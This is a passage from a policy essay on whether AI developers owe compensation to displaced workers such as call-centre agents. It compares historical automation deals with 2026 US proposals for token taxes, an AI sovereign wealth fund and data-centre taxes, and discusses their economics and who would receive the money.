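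Employers still pay container royalties to current dockworkers. The Federal Maritime Commission records that in 2018 employers raised their overall payment under the coast-wide contract from $5.10 to $5.45 a ton. After a three-day strike in 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) won back the full royalty funds in a contract that runs to 2030 and covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

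### Coal, railways and British redundancy pay

American coal miners won a royalty in May 1946, after a strike during which the government had taken over the mines. Mine owners paid five cents a ton into a fund for pensions and medical care, rising to forty cents by 1952. Because the charge was per ton, replacing miners with machines didn't reduce what the owners paid, as it would have under a payroll tax. In return for these benefits and higher pay, the union largely accepted the machines. The number of soft-coal miners fell from about 416,000 in 1950 to 169,000 in 1960, and coal sales were too weak to keep the fund healthy. In 1960 its trustees withdrew medical cover from the miners the machines had hurt most, those who had been out of work for more than a year.

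American railways and their unions signed the Washington Job Protection Agreement in 1936. A worker who lost a job because two railways combined their operations received 60% of their previous pay for up to five years, depending on length of service. Someone who moved to a worse-paid job could receive the difference. A law that temporarily protected railway jobs was about to expire, and the companies agreed partly because Congress was considering something stricter. The agreement didn't cover workers displaced by new technology on a single railway. Congress later required similar protection in railway mergers, and that requirement still applies.

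Britain's Redundancy Payments Act 1965 covered nearly every industry and applied whatever the reason a job was lost. Employers had to pay redundant staff with at least two years' service a lump sum based on age, years worked and weekly pay, up to a limit. The government refunded much of the cost from a levy on all employers, but phased out the refunds in the 1980s. Under the original formula, a 45-year-old agent with ten years' service would get up to 12 weeks' pay, and a 25-year-old with two years' service would get up to two weeks' pay. Many of the 400 agents wouldn't have worked long enough to get anything.

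### Union contracts on AI

Some recent contracts require employers to pay workers they replace with AI. Under terms the Culinary Workers Union won in Las Vegas in late 2023, hotel and casino staff who lose their jobs to AI or other technology get $2,000 in severance for each year worked. An agent with three years' service would get $6,000, a little under two months' pay.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a different kind of payment from the film and television studios the same year. A producer who films an actor to make a digital replica, then uses the replica in the actor's place, generally has to pay for the days the actor would have worked. This protects the actor who is copied, but not one who loses a part to a wholly invented character. For those characters, the studios agreed only to tell the union and bargain over whether to pay anything. The Writers Guild's 2023 contract protected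 writers' pay and credit when studios use AI, but didn't require studios to pay for using it.

The Atlantic dockers' contract requires employers to hire people rather than pay off workers replaced by machines. According to Fortune (2025), ports have more freedom to bring in new machinery but must hire new workers when they do, and they can't automate fully. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* says that ports with semi-automated cranes will still need fewer workers than they would without them, and predicts that the cranes will spread anyway.

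In all of these deals except the musicians', the employer or another company using the new method paid, and its maker didn't.

| Scheme | Who paid | How it came about | What the payment depended on | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians, 1943 | Makers of records | Bargained, after a ban on recording | Records sold | Musicians generally, many of them part-time |
| Pacific docks, 1960 | Users of the machines | Bargained | A fixed yearly sum | Registered dockers, most of whom kept their jobs |
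| Atlantic docks, 1960 | Users | Arbitration, after a dispute over containers | Tons of container cargo | Dockers still working |
| Coal, 1946 | Users | Bargained, with the government running the mines | Tons of coal | Working and retired miners, less so the long-term unemployed |
| Railways, 1936 | Merging railways | Bargained, under threat of a law | Lost jobs and pay | Displaced workers |
| Britain, 1965 | Employers, partly through a levy | Legislated | Redundancies | Displaced workers with two years' service |
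| Las Vegas hotels, 2023 | Users | Bargained | Layoffs caused by technology | Displaced workers |

Payments tied to layoffs reached the people who were laid off, while payments tied to the use of the machines went into a fund, and much of that money went to people who still had jobs. That is to be expected when unions help decide how to spend the money, because people who have left an industry usually stop voting in its union. But a charge on use doesn't require anyone to prove what caused a layoff, and it could help the 23-year-old whom nobody hired. A legislature could charge for use and still reach the workers who lost out by having someone other than the current workforce decide who gets the money.

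### Could call centre agents do the same?

The musicians and dockers won because the companies needed their labor. Ships were expensive to keep idle in port, and Decca couldn't record a new dance tune without a band. Each union also represented nearly everyone in the trade, so a company couldn't easily hire someone else. It was also clear who could claim, because the Pacific employers had a list of registered dockers and the federation had its members.

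The 400 agents have little of this leverage. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, though some call centres run by the big phone companies are unionised. If the agents strike, the call centre can send their calls to another site or, if the new system can already do the work, turn it on and use the strike to test it. The agents have the most leverage before the system works, while the vendor still needs their recorded calls and corrections, but the call centre usually owns the recordings.

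The agents are easy to identify because the call centre knows whom it dismissed. Junior programmers are worse off, because few programmers belong to a union and many of the young people who lose out are never hired. If senior programmers did organise, they might accept fewer jobs for newcomers in return for their own job security, as the Pacific dockers did.

Call centre agents can't put much pressure on an AI developer because they don't work for it, so they can't withdraw their labour. The musicians' union could put pressure on record companies by striking in 1942 because its members included both the people who made records and the people whom records replaced. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the recording musicians is the researchers who taught the model to understand regional accents. They could in principle refuse to work until the company paid into a fund for call centre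 staff. But the recording musicians did something similar because their union ordered them to, and they eventually rebelled.

A legislature can make up for workers' lack of bargaining power, as Parliament did in 1965. We also can't infer what the agents are owed from their weak bargaining position. Decca started paying without being persuaded that it owed unemployed musicians a living, and an agent who can't hold up a ship or a recording session may have as good a claim as a docker or musician who can.

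## What would current proposals make AI developers pay?

Congress could make AI developers pay the call centre agents they displace, who have no way to force payment themselves. In 2026 several members proposed taxing AI companies, mostly out of concern for displaced workers. None of the plans had become law by early December, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. The plans differ on whom to tax and who should get the money, and some sponsors' reasons for the tax don't match how they would spend it.

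### A tax on tokens

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044, on August 6, and the House referred it to two committees. A developer would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever was larger, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, often a short word or part of a longer one, and developers charge business customers by the token. The 2% and 3% rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they would increase as it rose above that. The bill uses a slightly broader measure of unemployment than the usual one, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an automated summary. The broader measure also counts people who have stopped looking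 for work because they think there are no jobs.

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, all of it from AI. Three per cent of that is $600 million. If its tokens are worth what customers paid for them, 2% of their value is $400 million, and the developer owes the higher figure, $600 million. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that taxing the higher figure would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. The developer would owe more than $600 million only if its tokens were worth more than $30 billion. That could happen if it also gave free users tokens that would have sold for $15 billion, which would raise the tax to $700 million. But it isn't certain that free tokens would count. PolicyRisk describes a tax on tokens processed, while Casar's office, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026),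 refers to the tokens that companies sell.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable, as Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI*. Economists often say it would be better to tax profits, but if the developer with $20 billion in revenue had $25 billion in costs, a profits tax would raise nothing from it, however many people its model had displaced. If it made a $6 billion profit, the ordinary 21% rate would raise $1.26 billion, about twice as much as Casar's tax. Casar's tax therefore matters most for a developer that is growing fast and losing money.

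The revenue would pay for a Work Protection Administration, modelled on the agency that put unemployed Americans to work in the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, unions and non-profit groups to hire people for work such as child care and building homes. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health insurance and paid family leave. Casar says that offering only retraining during mass unemployment would be like giving swimming lessons on the Titanic, and calls a small basic income for everyone "dystopic".

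If each of these jobs cost $60,000 a year, the developer's $600 million would pay for 10,000 of them. The Business Engineer roughly estimates the whole industry's revenue at $11 billion a month. Three per cent of that revenue would be about $4 billion a year, enough to pay for 66,000 jobs. That is a reasonable response to the 142,393 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026.

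The proposed tax on AI companies' revenue would raise far too little for a real unemployment crisis. If unemployment rose from 4% to 10%, the low end of the range Dario Amodei warned about in 2025, roughly ten million more Americans would be out of work. Hiring them all would cost $600 billion a year. Even a 10% tax would raise that much only if AI companies' revenue reached $6 trillion a year.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about job losses and will pay for the response if it is right. Her argument assumes that developers' revenue grows along with the job losses, but competition could keep their prices very low. If a system that cost $4,000 a year replaced a call-centre agent earning $40,000, the 3% tax on it would be $120 a year. The agent would lose her whole wage, and nearly all the savings would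 go to the call centre and its customers, whom the bill doesn't tax.

### Half of the company

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would take shares instead of money. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on June 18. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, large AI models or advanced robots, so it would cover chip makers and cloud companies as well as developers. Osmonbekov describes it as a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the bill names no companies as payers.

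A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 and give them to a public fund. It would pay no cash, but every existing owner's stake would halve, for example from 2% of the company to 1%. The accent researcher from the earlier example would lose about half the value of her stock.

The levy isn't really one-time, because the company would also have to give the fund a free share for every new one it issued later, including shares it paid to staff. Suppose the company is worth $100 billion after the first levy, with the fund owning half, and sells new shares to raise $10 billion. The company is then worth $110 billion, and the fund's half has risen from $50 billion to $55 billion. The earlier private owners lose that $5 billion, so they would have a good reason to prefer that the company borrow instead.

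Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. That would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American, roughly what Alaska paid each resident from its oil fund in 2025. The fund might struggle to raise the cash, because under the bill these payments can't require it to sell its shares, and companies that lose money rarely pay dividends.

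The public's half of the shares in each large developer would also carry votes. A seven-person commission would use them to put directors on each company's board. Those directors would have to pursue worker welfare among other goals, even at the expense of profit. In principle, they could press a developer to build tools for call centre agents instead of systems that replace them. But the commission couldn't use its votes to coordinate competing companies. If one developer held back alone, the call centre could buy from another, so the public would still have trouble slowing any of them down.

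### Data centres and other targets

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, wants to tax the data centres where AI runs. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), published in August by the committee's Democratic staff, would charge data centre operators a "low single-digit" percentage of their receipts and deny new data centres several tax breaks. At a 2% rate, a cloud company that rented a developer $10 billion of computing a year would owe $200 million on that income, and would probably try to add it to the rent.

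Some companies run their own AI in their own data centres, so they pay no rent. For the largest operators, the staff would estimate what a centre should earn by adding a profit margin to its costs, and would tax that amount if it was higher than the actual receipts. The paper also covers data centres in space.

The tax would also fall on computing that displaces nobody, such as storing bank records. The staff justify it by citing higher energy prices, pressure on land and water, and the prospect of "workforce upheaval". They did not settle how the money would be used, though Wyden wants to prioritize people harmed by AI. In October he followed with a proposal to impose the tax and remove tax breaks, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*.

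Under a separate Wyden bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, and more kinds of workers would qualify (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). If the benefit replaced half of an agent's $40,000 salary, the extra 26 weeks would be worth $10,000 to her, and she wouldn't have to show that AI had taken her job.

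In September Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would use taxes on technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" (Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026)). The money would go to training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a tax of one cent on each kilowatt-hour that data centres use. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year for uses such as public lands, affordable housing and hazardous waste cleanup, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

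### What technology leaders say they would accept

Some people in the technology industry support taxes of this kind. In his 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei suggested that about 3% of the revenue from using AI models could go to the government for redistribution, and acknowledged that this wasn't in his economic interest. In August 2026, Bill Gates called for taxes on tokens and robots because he thinks the current tax system nudges companies towards replacing people with machines. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company was willing to pay a 10% token tax. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the proposed taxes.

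*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI developers voluntarily sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous relative to the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives away nothing from profits up to 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

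World output is now about $120 trillion, so the developer with $20 billion in revenue would owe nothing even if all of it were profit. A company with profits of $2.4 trillion would owe about $250 billion. Companies might be persuaded to sign early, because profits on that scale are unlikely and the promise therefore costs them little when they make it. But the 400 agents would get nothing from it if AI displaced them while the developer was still losing money.

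### A debt, a share or a source of revenue?

ITEP, a tax policy think tank, says Congress could use its taxing power to share income more fairly, address the specific harms AI does, or acquire a stake in AI companies. These are policy goals, and they don't settle what each plan implies about the developer's obligations.

The civil rights leader Al Sharpton, who supports Kelly's bill, makes the clearest statement that developers owe displaced workers a debt. He says in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) that under the bill companies profiting from AI "have an obligation to the workers that technology displaces". But Kelly's fund would also help jobseekers and communities generally, according to *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).

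Casar also wants the companies to pay for the harm, but his bill would fund new jobs open to anyone rather than compensate the people harmed. An agent who found work at $30,000 would get nothing for the $10,000 a year she had lost, while someone whose factory had closed for reasons unrelated to AI could be hired.

The amounts don't match the harm either. Suppose the call centre pays the developer $8 million a year for a system that replaces 400 agents, whose wages total $16 million a year. The 3% tax on that contract is $240,000 a year, or $600 per agent. The agents' combined losses could be around $22 million, and the tax would take more than 90 years to raise that much. If a rival's model would have replaced them three months later anyway, the developer might owe them only $4 million, but raising even that would take almost 17 years.

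Still, a tax on the whole industry fits the argument that developers can be jointly responsible for layoffs that would have happened without any one of them. Casar's tax doesn't require deciding whose model caused a layoff. It would also satisfy part of Duncan's theory, because the owners of the invention would pay, but Duncan would want the money to go to the people the invention made worse off.

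Sanders's bill is based on the claim that AI is a public resource, built from books, songs, computer code and conversations that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" from the public. If the payment is meant to make up for that theft, giving it to everyone makes some sense, since almost everyone who has written anything online has contributed a little. An equal payment suits the translators less well. Marta, whose 20 novels went into the training data, and Jonas, who lost his living, would each get the same $1,000 as a neighbour who had never published a word. Someone who rejects the claim of theft could still support the fund because AI developers depend on publicly funded research, but that reason doesn't concern displacement.

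Wyden's tax and Gates's are mainly ways to raise money. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on work, according to Ramzanali, so the government will need another source if workers lose their wages. A report by the Windfall Trust put the worst-case loss at 15% of tax revenue in developed countries (Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*), though the Congressional Budget Office has said new kinds of work might make up for the loss. Anyone who thinks the state has the main duty to the 400 agents can support such a tax without deciding whether the developer owes them anything. They could just as well support a higher tax on all profits, which Parr prefers.

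Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* estimates the cost of insuring workers against disruption from AI. With insurance, the moral question becomes who should pay the premium. If all taxpayers pay, the scheme is close to the one Parr thinks workers would choose for themselves. If employers pay more when they dismiss more people, the scheme also holds them responsible for creating the risk. Charging developers a premium would need a further argument, perhaps that they know best how fast the risk is growing.

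None of these proposals would settle the complaint against a developer that lied about its model to win the call centre's business. The developer would owe the 3% tax whether or not it lied, so paying the tax can't make up for the lie.

### Who would really bear the tax?

A company that pays a tax can pass some of the cost on to its customers. In Lehr and Restrepo's example, a developer with no competitors spends 50 cents to supply an hour of AI work and makes the most profit by charging 75 cents. A 3% tax on revenue raises its most profitable price to about 77.3 cents. The extra 2.3 cents goes to the government, so the developer still makes 25 cents an hour, but customers buy about 9% fewer hours and its profit falls by about 9%.

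For every 100 hours the developer used to sell, the government collects about $2.12 in tax. Customers lose about $2.22 and the developer about $2.18, so together they lose more than $2 for each $1 raised. The loss is this large because customers in the example cut back sharply when the price rises, and the price was already above cost. Agents who still compete with the system would gain a little, since replacing them would cost slightly more.

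However, if the number of calls is fixed and the developer already charges as much as it can before the call centre goes back to human agents, it can't raise the price, and the tax comes out of its profit. When competition keeps margins thin, though, developers can't absorb a tax for long, so they would pass it on to vendors, who would pass it on to call centres and eventually to callers.

Whether that matters depends on why the developer is paying. If it owes a debt, it shouldn't be able to pass the cost on to a pensioner calling about her electricity. But if everyone who gains from AI should help those who lose, the pensioner should contribute too, since she has gained from cheaper calls, and a tax that raises the price she pays is a fairly good way to collect her share. Sanders's levy would be harder to pass on, because it takes part of the company's ownership without adding to the cost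 of an hour of AI, so most of it would fall on existing shareholders.

Tax officials will also find it hard to separate AI from other software. A vendor could sell the call centre a single package of phone lines, customer records and an AI agent, and say that the AI accounted for a tenth of the price. Casar's tax on the developer avoids part of this problem when the vendor buys the model from another company, but if the vendor built its own model, officials would have to value it.

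Businesses can avoid the sale by downloading an "open-weight" model, which anyone may run on their own computers. Under Casar's bill, a company using such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This would close the loophole, but it would bring back the question that caused so much trouble in trade adjustment assistance (TAA). Officials would have to decide whether a call centre had installed the model to cut staff or to answer calls at night, and the call centre would have a financial reason to claim the second.

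### What economists say about taxing machines

Economists generally advise against taxing the things businesses buy from one another. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government with a wide enough choice of other taxes should let firms produce in the cheapest way, and then tax people's income or spending. A token tax goes against this advice, since hospitals and call centres buy tokens to provide their own services. The Tax Policy Center adds that an AI tax probably can't both raise a lot of money and slow AI down much, because a sharp drop in the use of AI would leave little to tax.

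Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found an exception in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, older workers in routine jobs can't change occupation, but young people can still choose one. The government can tax people by income but not by occupation. A tax on robots keeps up the pay of routine workers, so the government can help them without raising income tax as much. They concluded that the tax is worthwhile until those workers retire and should then be zero. This supports a temporary tax for the sake of a 50-year-old agent but gives no reason for a permanent one.

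*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, estimates that the best tax on robots would be between 1% and 3.7%. Casar's starting rates fall within that range, though factory robots may not be a good guide to language models. The paper also shows that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows, whereas Casar's rate would rise.

Lehr and Restrepo find that high prices become a worse way to help workers as AI spreads, which suggests why the tax rate might fall. Casar could answer that his rate rises to pay for more jobs, not to protect wages. These models also assume that workers accept lower wages and keep working. If millions of people couldn't find work, a tax that paid for useful jobs would be worth more than the models imply.

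Casar and Gates also want to correct a tax system that favours machines. In the earlier example, the worker cost her employer about $107 and the software cost about $95. A 3% tax would raise the price of the software to about $98, so the employer would still choose it. The tax would have to reach about 12% before the worker was cheaper. The Tax Foundation denies that the system favours machines, because companies can deduct wages in full immediately but have often had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. This argument leaves out the payroll and income taxes on the worker's pay, which the figures behind the example include. If companies do automate too much, discouraging some automation would be a benefit of the tax.

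Several think tanks would rather change taxes on investment income in general. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, whom Leddy quotes, warn that a tax specifically on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope". They expect most of the gains from AI to go to owners of capital, whose income the government already taxes more lightly than wages. Changing taxes on investment income would affect the call centre's shareholders as well as the developer's, which is an advantage if the call centre keeps most of the savings.

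### Would the money reach the right workers?

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached only a minority of the workers who lost their jobs to trade, largely because applicants had to prove that imports caused the loss. The new plans mostly avoid that problem by paying for benefits that don't depend on why someone lost a job.

| Scheme | Who pays | What triggers payment | Does anyone have to prove the cause? | Who receives the money |
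|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAA | Taxpayers | An approved petition after layoffs | Yes, that trade caused the layoffs | Workers covered by the petition who sign up |
| Casar's token tax | Developers, and companies that use open-weight models to cut staff costs | Sales of AI, at a rate that rises with unemployment | Only for open-weight models | People hired for publicly funded jobs |
| Sanders's fund | Shareholders of companies with large AI businesses | Passing the $200 million threshold, then each new issue of shares | No | Everyone in the United States |
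| Wyden's data centre tax | Data centre operators | Receipts from data centres | No | Undecided, with priority for people harmed by AI |
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign it | Enormous profits | No | People around the world |

The 23-year-old who never got a first job could benefit from Casar's or Sanders's plan, but not from TAA. Including her, though, means that the agents who lost most get no more than anyone else. A public job might suit a healthy agent of 30, but a 60-year-old with a bad back might be better off with wage insurance or early retirement. Casar's bill isn't a compensation scheme, though it lets the new agency spend up to a fifth of its money on training, according to PolicyRisk.

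Displaced workers in other countries would get almost nothing. Suppose an American insurer replaces a call centre in Manila with an AI system, and 400 agents lose their jobs. The developer pays the American tax on the sale, and the money creates jobs in Ohio. If the developer owes something to the workers it displaces, it owes at least as much to those in Manila, who have a weaker safety net. The problem is more obvious in Sanders's bill, which says that AI draws on the knowledge of humanity and must benefit humanity, but spends the money on people in the United States.

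A national plan is easier to defend if the payments are based on a duty among citizens, since Americans can reasonably ask their own government to look after them first. But that argument relies little on the developer's part in causing the job losses, which would apply equally to workers abroad. The Windfall Clause is the only one of these plans that is global from the start, but under the schedule above a company would give away less than 1% of its profits until they passed about $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has earned in a year. A more practical step would be to give a fixed share of a token tax to countries that lose a lot of outsourced work, though Congress seems unlikely to agree.

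Tax Foundation researchers quoted by Leddy warn that taxing data centres in the United States may push new ones overseas, where Wyden's tax might not reach them. Wyden's staff say they have yet to decide how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers. A tax on sales to American customers would be harder to escape by moving, because it would depend more on where the call centre is than on where the data centre is.

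Charging developers could make employers feel less responsible for the workers they replace. In the example above, the call centre saves $8 million a year by replacing its agents. If the developer passes on the whole 3% tax, the call centre still saves about $7.75 million, and its managers can tell the agents that the price of the system already includes a contribution to public jobs. Britain's early redundancy scheme had a similar weakness, because the government refunded much of what each employer paid out.

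Congress could tax both developers and employers. Several of the 34 possible taxes Ramzanali lists would fall on employers, including a tax on layoffs and a surcharge for displaced workers. A tax of $5,000 per layoff would cost the call centre $2 million for its 400 agents, and nobody would need to prove that AI was the reason. But it would make companies more cautious about hiring, which would hurt the 23-year-old again, and it would not apply to a call centre that stopped replacing people who left. A tax on the developer's sales would still apply in that case. Many voters seem to have the employer in mind. Ramzanali cites a June 2026 poll in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to pay for help for workers, and that phrase fits the call centre better than the developer.
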